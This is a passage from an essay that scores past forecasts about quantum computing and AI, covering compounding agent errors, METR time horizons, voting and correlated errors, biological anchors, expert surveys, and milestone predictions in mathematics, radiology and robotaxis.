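| Neven, in The Quantum Insider | 2025 | Commercial use within five years | Open |
| Aaronson | 2025 | Fault-tolerant Shor by November 2028 "a live possibility" | Open |
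| IBM | 2025 | Community confirms quantum advantage by end of 2026 | Claimed in July, still contested |
| Mosca and Piani | 2025 | 28–49% for code-breaking within 10 years | Open |

The people who set goals for the field have made the largest errors so far. The ARDA panel gave its experimenters ten years, and they needed more than twenty. Google's researchers gave five years, and nine have passed. Dyakonov erred in the other direction by predicting that the technology would collapse. His was a worse kind of mistake because it shows he misunderstood the technology, whereas someone who understands it well can still expect it too early.

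The independent experts did best, but their forecasts were also the safest. The National Academies' forecast has been right because nothing happened, and predicting no change over a decade is usually safe for a technology this difficult. The calibration of the expert surveys can't be judged until their first ten-year windows close. The statistical model erred in a way that none of the people did. Its fixed target made the final date too late, while its hardware assumptions may well have been too optimistic, as its makers warned. These errors would partly cancel, so even a correct date would not show that the method was sound.

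### What the forecasts were for

People can decide when to replace encryption without knowing the most likely date for a quantum computer that breaks it. An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists, so Mosca argued in 2015 that anything meant to stay secret for a long time must move to new encryption well before then. A bank that needs eight years to replace its systems and must keep its records secret for another seven has to start fifteen years ahead. In 2015, a one-in-seven chance of a break by 2026 was reason enough for that bank to begin at once, and this would have been the right decision even though no quantum computer broke the encryption by then.

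HSBC's *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response* cites the expert survey's range of 28 to 49 percent and the falling resource estimates as reasons to prepare now. In 2026 Google changed its readiness target to 2029. *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026), a post on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Deeplinks blog, attributes the change to two new papers, so Google was responding to a revised estimate of the attack rather than to a new machine.

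Nearly every probability in the table is for breaking RSA-2048, and that choice may have misled some users about how long they had. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, calls it "materially misguided" because 256-bit elliptic curves are likely to be broken much earlier. A company that relies on elliptic curves and plans around these probabilities would be planning for the wrong date, even if every forecaster were perfectly calibrated.

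## The argument that errors accumulate in long AI tasks

The claim that noise must ruin any long quantum computation has a close counterpart in AI. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and each new token depends on the ones before it. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that such a model can't stay correct for long. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

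$$(1-e)^n.$$

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) uses an example error rate of 1 percent per token. At that rate, 100 tokens are all correct about 37 percent of the time, and 1,000 tokens are all correct 0.004 percent of the time. Unruh's calculation for a memory of unprotected qubits had the same form. According to *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), LeCun and others view language models as "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", in which a small deviation grows as the text gets longer.

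People now make the same argument about agents, AI models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. But by late 2026 the best agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a week, so at least one of the argument's premises must be wrong.

### Three premises

The formula holds only if every step has the same error rate, errors at different steps are independent, and no later step can repair an earlier error.

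The third premise is the least realistic. An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the bug has made a mistake and still succeeded. Even without tools, models often revise earlier statements as they write.

The error rate isn't uniform either, because most tokens hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* divides an answer into $k$ key tokens, where the model makes a real decision, and $n-k$ others, and estimates

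$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If 20 tokens out of 1,000 are decisions, each with a 1 percent error rate, and the rest are harmless, the answer is correct 82 percent of the time. Counting only the decisions changes how fast reliability falls but not the form of the decline, since a longer task usually has more decisions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more careful version of LeCun's argument, in which any output close enough to a reference answer counts as acceptable. In that version, a mistake is dangerous because the model has to continue from text that already contains it.

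The independence premise is commonly misunderstood. At a given average error rate, mistakes that cluster leave more runs error-free, because further mistakes in a run that already has one don't spoil another run. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gets this backward for error-free runs when it treats the formula as an upper limit on success, on the grounds that correlated errors can only make things worse. Clustering is also why the data on error-free quantum runs did not count against Gil Kalai's conjecture. Correlation is harmful when someone tries to correct errors by comparing several attempts.

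### How long a task can be

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, they fitted a curve of its success rate against the time people needed. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

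| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they credited the gains partly to better recovery from mistakes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

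The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often only estimated how long people would need for them. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newest figure comes from a longer set of tasks, introduced in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and most of the human times for those tasks are also estimates.

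The trend is more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a doubling may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which covers 228 of METR's tasks, found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

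LeCun's formula can accommodate this growth if the error rate keeps falling. A task of $H$ steps succeeds half the time when $(1-e)^H = 1/2$, so

$$H = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a model has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With a rate of 0.1 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this makes progress easy to miss. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent on a test of single steps looks as if progress is levelling off, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

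### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that a single number per agent explained much of METR's early data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

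which is the law of radioactive decay, with the 50 percent time horizon $T_{50}$ as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes only a quarter of two-day tasks.

Under the model, an agent's 80 percent horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times its 50 percent horizon. METR had measured an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Its March 2026 figures, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites, are about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Both ratios are reasonably close to the predicted one for such noisy data. If the model held for GPT-6 Astra, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would mean a 99 percent horizon of only about 35 minutes.

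Ord's finding supported the form of LeCun's argument, with minutes in place of tokens, but not its conclusion, because the formula allows the error rate to fall. On Ord's model, the chance of failing in each minute of human work fell from about 16 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 0.03 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4 percent for the longer tasks. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but that the slower decline could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

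By 2026 he had dropped the constant rate for AI as well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his new view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Taken at face value, this would weaken the compounding argument, because an agent would become more reliable the further it gets.

Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Across the whole set, the apparent failure rate is 28 percent in the first hour and 7 percent in the tenth, even though the rate never changes within any task. The apparent rate falls because most failures on the harder tasks happen early, leaving mostly easier tasks in the later hours. METR's data also include tasks that differ in difficulty despite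 their similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. Zhao describes an anonymous 2026 analysis that used repeated runs to allow for differences in difficulty. It found that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded. But the analysis relied on the assumption that longer tasks aren't inherently harder per minute, which could not be checked with its data.

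### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

All of these analyses treat the first hour of a ten-hour task as no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption in four preregistered experiments on two openly available reasoning models. Zhao gave the models the same problem in two versions, one with twice as many steps as the other, and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The models were less accurate on those early steps in the longer version every time. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of data that the models had to search.

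Sinha and colleagues found a second way the error rate is not constant. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so any failures came from carrying out the steps. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the text they were continuing contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* describes an earlier case, in which models were better at predicting the last digit of a product when the digits before it were correct.

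These two results favor LeCun's argument because both make long tasks harder than the simple formula predicts. But Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes had less effect when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the effect is not inherent in writing one token at a time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that the model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned this way.

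Asking a model to reconsider its answer does not reliably fix errors, because it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Haroche and Raimond had the same worry about quantum error correction. Whether reconsidering helps depends largely on whether the model gets new information, such as the result of running its program.

### A million steps by majority vote

Voting corrects errors without requiring a model to recognize its own mistakes. Unlike a qubit's state, text can be copied, so a user can give a model the same text several times and choose the next step by vote.

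Take a task of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 1 percent per step. With one try per step, it succeeds 0.004 percent of the time. Now take three independent tries at each step and keep the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two tries do, which has probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

and $0.9997^{1000}$ is about 74 percent. With five tries, at least three have to fail. That happens about once in 100,000 steps, and the whole task succeeds 99 percent of the time.

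This assumes that the tries fail independently. Suppose that on a further 0.1 percent of steps, some feature of the problem causes every try to give the same wrong answer. More tries can't correct those errors, so the task's success rate can't exceed $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent.

| Tries per step | Independent errors only | With a shared error on 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
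| 3 | 74% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 36% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 37% |

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a version of this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into single moves and kept asking for each move until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of the others. If each try is correct with probability $p$ and the wrong tries all agree, the wrong answer wins with probability

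$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

For $p = 0.99$, each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by 99. With a lead of three, the system would finish the whole puzzle about 34 percent of the time, and with a lead of four, about 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a hundred times longer needs a lead about one vote larger. Even if one try in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would be enough. In much the same way, each increase in code distance divides the error rate of a logical qubit.

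The system finished the puzzle without an error, which refutes the claim that a process built from an unreliable language model must fail on a long enough task. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Its steps are obvious, a fixed rule determines every move, and each step requires knowing only the current position of the disks. In most long tasks, much of the work is figuring out what the steps should be.

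### Mistakes that models share

The right-hand column of the table is the AI version of Kalai's objection that correlated errors defeat quantum error correction. Hardly anyone has tested his conjecture, but the correlation between AI models' errors is easy to measure by giving many models the same questions and counting how often they make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) did this with 349 models on one collection of test results, 71 on another, and 20 on a résumé-rating task. On one of the test collections, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would give 33 percent. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both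 got wrong. The errors of more accurate models were also more correlated, so better models may add less to a vote than their individual scores suggest.

Nearly all models make some of the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. Every model failed the same 160 questions, about 1.3 percent of the total, and on one of them all 37 gave the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, in which case the models were right. Even so, the 0.1 percent shared failure rate in the voting example is not pessimistic for questions this difficult.

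*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 80 percent of the time would have been right on more than 99 percent of questions.

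These are exam questions put to different models, whereas Meyerson and colleagues sampled the same model repeatedly on small steps. METR's repeated runs are closer to that case, but they cover whole tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on every run, and taking a vote among its attempts would not help with those.

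The Towers of Hanoi run also gives an upper limit on shared errors for that puzzle. If all tries had been wrong together on three steps in a million, the system would have had about a 4 percent chance of finishing without an error. Correlation between AI errors therefore varies greatly with the task. It was negligible for moving disks by a known rule and severe for questions of law. Kalai, by contrast, proposes a single lower limit for each kind of quantum hardware.

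### Where someone can check the answer

On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, but at least one model was right 98.4 percent of the time. Someone who could recognize a correct answer would have achieved the higher score from the same responses. Reliability on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the work is easy to check.

Suppose each step has a 1 percent error rate, and a checker catches 99 percent of the errors and sends those steps back for another try. Only one step in 10,000 then goes wrong unnoticed, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If the agent makes the same mistake on every try, a check can still catch it, and the agent then stops at a known point instead of building on a wrong result.

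People can easily check software by running tests, although tests can miss errors that nobody thought to test for. They can also easily check mathematical proofs written in a language that a proof-checking program can read. There is no easy check for choosing a research direction, or for much of management, law and policy, where the only options may be to rely on another person's judgment or wait several years.

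Quantum error correction has no such gap, because the syndrome measurements of a quantum code work the same way whatever the program is computing and don't depend on knowing the right answer. This is largely why the threshold theorem could cover computations of any length. No theorem gives a threshold for open-ended AI tasks, which may have no fixed list of steps or agreed definition of an error. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) comes closest, using results from coding theory to explain why splitting and cross-checking worked for Meyerson and colleagues. Those results apply when an agent's message is either sound or missing, so they don't cover agents that debate one another, whose messages can be wrong yet sound confident and persuasive.

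METR scores its tasks automatically, so its time horizons measure performance on work that is easy to check. Its November update added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The best model was "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) similarly found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

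Data from inside the AI companies also show a gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. According to Faisal, the writer Ramez Naam put the 80 percent time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

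Compounding errors alone don't explain these figures. On Ord's half-life model, an agent that completes 46 percent of three-hour tasks should complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 50 minutes, not 16 minutes. If both figures describe roughly the same agents, many short tasks must be failing for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context or impossible requests. Naam's ratios are also less direct than they look, because he inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities.

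## Forecasts and denials of AI capabilities, scored the same way

The scoring used for quantum computers also works for claims about AI, as long as they name a capability, a date or a limit. In the 1950s and 1960s, the best-known misses came from researchers who expected machines to match people within a decade or two. Since 2020, the larger misses have mostly been underestimates, at least for work done on a computer. Forecasters and skeptics called tasks distant or impossible, and models did them within a few years. Optimists still have a poor record on driverless cars and radiology.

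### The first optimists

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their original sources to see whether the field's history of hype is a reason to discount today's forecasts. He put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, in 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994.

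Some of the most quoted predictions are unreliably reported. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists is better evidence of what researchers expected. About 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

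After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The early 1980s boom was in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. The argument that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines too soon therefore rests mostly on one earlier period and a fairly small group of people. The argument was a fair reason for caution, like Rolf Landauer's memory of failed computing hardware, but it couldn't show that any particular later forecast was wrong.

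### Cotra's biological anchors

Another way to forecast AI is to estimate how much computing the brain does and when engineers will have as much. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

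In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed estimate of this kind. She asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Epoch AI summarizes her six guesses, called "biological anchors", for how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
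| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. She assigned the last 10 percent of the probability to all six guesses being too low. She then projected how fast developers would reach the required amount of computing through cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms, which get the same ability out of less computing. Multiplying these trends gives the growth in "effective compute". In her model, the chance of transformative AI was about 8 percent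 by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait is roughly

$$t = \frac{\log(C_{\text{needed}}/C_{2020})}{\log g}.$$

GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, so the most heavily weighted anchor was $3 \times 10^{11}$ times further on. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. At the first rate the gap closes in about 21 years, and at the second in about 11, which means 2041 or 2031. (Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow down and also gave weight to the larger anchors.)

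Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from underestimating algorithmic progress. She was close on budgets and chip prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200 percent. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 14-fold and 59,000-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three recent estimates that the computing needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months.

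Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, where the halving time had been 16 months, and she assumed that progress toward a transformative model would be slower still. Progress was faster, probably because researchers had already found most of the easy savings in image recognition. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and when she announced the draft she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". A blogger called Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness early but mentioned it only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, objected that she had entered algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range, which made the forecast overconfident.

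A second input may also have been weak. *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's objection to Cotra's estimate of the efficiency gap between machine learning and the brain. She based the estimate partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

Resource estimates for breaking encryption also fell faster than forecasters allowed for. Sevilla and Riedel assumed that the size of the quantum computer needed would stay fixed. Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train transformative AI would fall, but far too slowly. Nobody can score her median date yet, because transformative AI has not arrived.

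### One questionnaire, two panels

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 machine-learning experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she put the same questions to a mostly new panel. Alexander graded both panels in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The first panel looked very accurate. Its median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and it had predicted that AI would write high-school history essays in 2023, the year Alexander judged that models managed it.

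The second panel had six more years of evidence but did much worse. By the time of the grading, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the panel predicted. The panel expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019. It also predicted that five things ChatGPT did three months after the survey would take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many of the experts put easy-sounding tasks a few years away and hard-sounding ones decades away, whatever year they were asked. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's expected date became three years later. This habit happened to give good answers in 2016, but by 2022 AI had progressed faster than it predicted. Google's forecasts of commercial quantum computing have the same fault, since they always put it five years away.

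The wording of a question could also move the answer by decades. The 2016 panel's median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. In the 2023 survey, the two answers were still 69 years apart. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, also distinguishes between asking for the year in which a milestone has a given probability and asking for its probability by a given year. For one image-recognition milestone, experts gave an even chance by 2020 when asked the first way and by 2026 when asked the second way. So the same experts can look accurate or six years off, depending on which answer someone grades.

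Alexander's grading stopped in 2023, and the 2016 panel's forecasts have looked worse since. The panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. The 2022 panel moved the date up to 2037, but AI was doing it by 2026.

### An olympiad gold at 2.3 percent

People with proven forecasting records missed this too. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", who had been among the most accurate in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's first 38 questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

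Michele Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that RSA-2048 would be broken, and it wasn't, which is little evidence about his judgment. A forecast is much more informative when the event happens after being given a very low probability. Superforecasters gave 2.3 percent to an AI result that then happened, while experts gave it 8.6 percent, so a person who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts by about 79 percent to 21. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models reached on three other AI tests, but all four questions depended on the same underlying progress, so they count as fewer than four independent failures.

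The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology. Both groups expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they actually were. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been much better. Epoch AI reports on 421 people who forecast AI's results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best model got 40.7. They were 7 points too high on a test of fixing real software and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. They did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also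 expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how long the best 80 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. The best was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the same experts saw an 80 percent chance of artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, arriving before 2100. Their median date if it does is 2050, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance by then.

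### Things models would never do

Yann LeCun's best-known argument, that errors compound with every token, had no date or task attached. He made a more specific claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly 14 months later. If LeCun replied that answering isn't understanding, his claim would no longer be about what a model can do, and it would need a different test.

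Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, has made both vague and testable claims about AI's limits. His March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* didn't say what the wall would stop, so nobody can score its title. Two months later he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk didn't accept. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents had done this in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Marcus specified arbitrary proofs, so one success doesn't settle the matter, but it is hard to think of a more demanding example. Another item on his list, working as a competent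 cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, is still open.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam in January 2023 and bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A in March. Caplan and Marcus both deserve credit for naming a task and a date, which few quantum skeptics did.

The baseline for quantum advantage kept rising as classical algorithms improved, while in AI people often change the test itself. Many early researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, but hardly anyone believed it once computers were winning. Changing a test can be reasonable, since a program may pass it without having the ability it was meant to measure, but the change is more convincing if the critic makes it before a program passes. The human baseline can also rise, because people who work with AI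 may get better at their jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025.

### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the clearest case because a computer can check the result, which leaves little room to argue about whether AI succeeded. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. That counts against the idea that models can only recombine what they have read.

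On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

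The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. At the start of 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving one. That year the median expert and the median superforecaster on a Forecasting Research Institute panel both gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030. OpenAI solved the one on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, a few months after the date Hassabis had suggested for his own company.

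Strictly, none of these forecasts has been settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, at least two years after publication. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier. If it takes seven again, the forecasters who gave AI a low chance of success by 2030 will score well because of the institute's timetable. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is even stricter, requiring the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its forecasters' median date is December 2035.

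No journal could easily publish the Riemann proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why.

Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems. They objected that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The dispute about quantum advantage shifted in the same way, from whether a machine could beat classical computers to whether the task was worth doing. But the mathematical results have a better claim to be useful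 than random circuit sampling does. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold whether or not anyone understands the proof.

### Radiologists, robotaxis and code

Optimists' forecasts have been least accurate when a machine had to work within a hospital or a city. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have now passed. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) found that American radiology programs had offered a record 1,208 training places that year. Software matches doctors on some narrow scan-reading tasks, but it does less well on scans from unfamiliar hospitals, and radiologists spend most of their time on work other than reading scans. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that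 he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars of all makes provided about 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute, expects that share to double each year, reaching 2.2 percent in 2027 and about 17 percent in 2030. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because regulators and manufacturers work at their own pace. The comparison fits taxis, but the revenue forecasts for 2025 show that adoption can also exceed even enthusiasts' expectations.

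Other company predictions are hard to score because they don't specify whose work they cover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but most listeners had understood him to be making a much broader prediction.

| Who | When | Claim | Test | Result by December 2026 |
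|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Computer chess champion within 10 years | Beat the human champion | 30 years late |
| Hinton | 2016 | AI better than radiologists in 5 to 10 years | Replace them at their job | Missed; right on some narrow tasks |
| Grace's first panel | 2016 | Top-journal theorems in 2066 | A publishable new proof | About 40 years too late |
| Musk | 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Cars in service | Missed by years |
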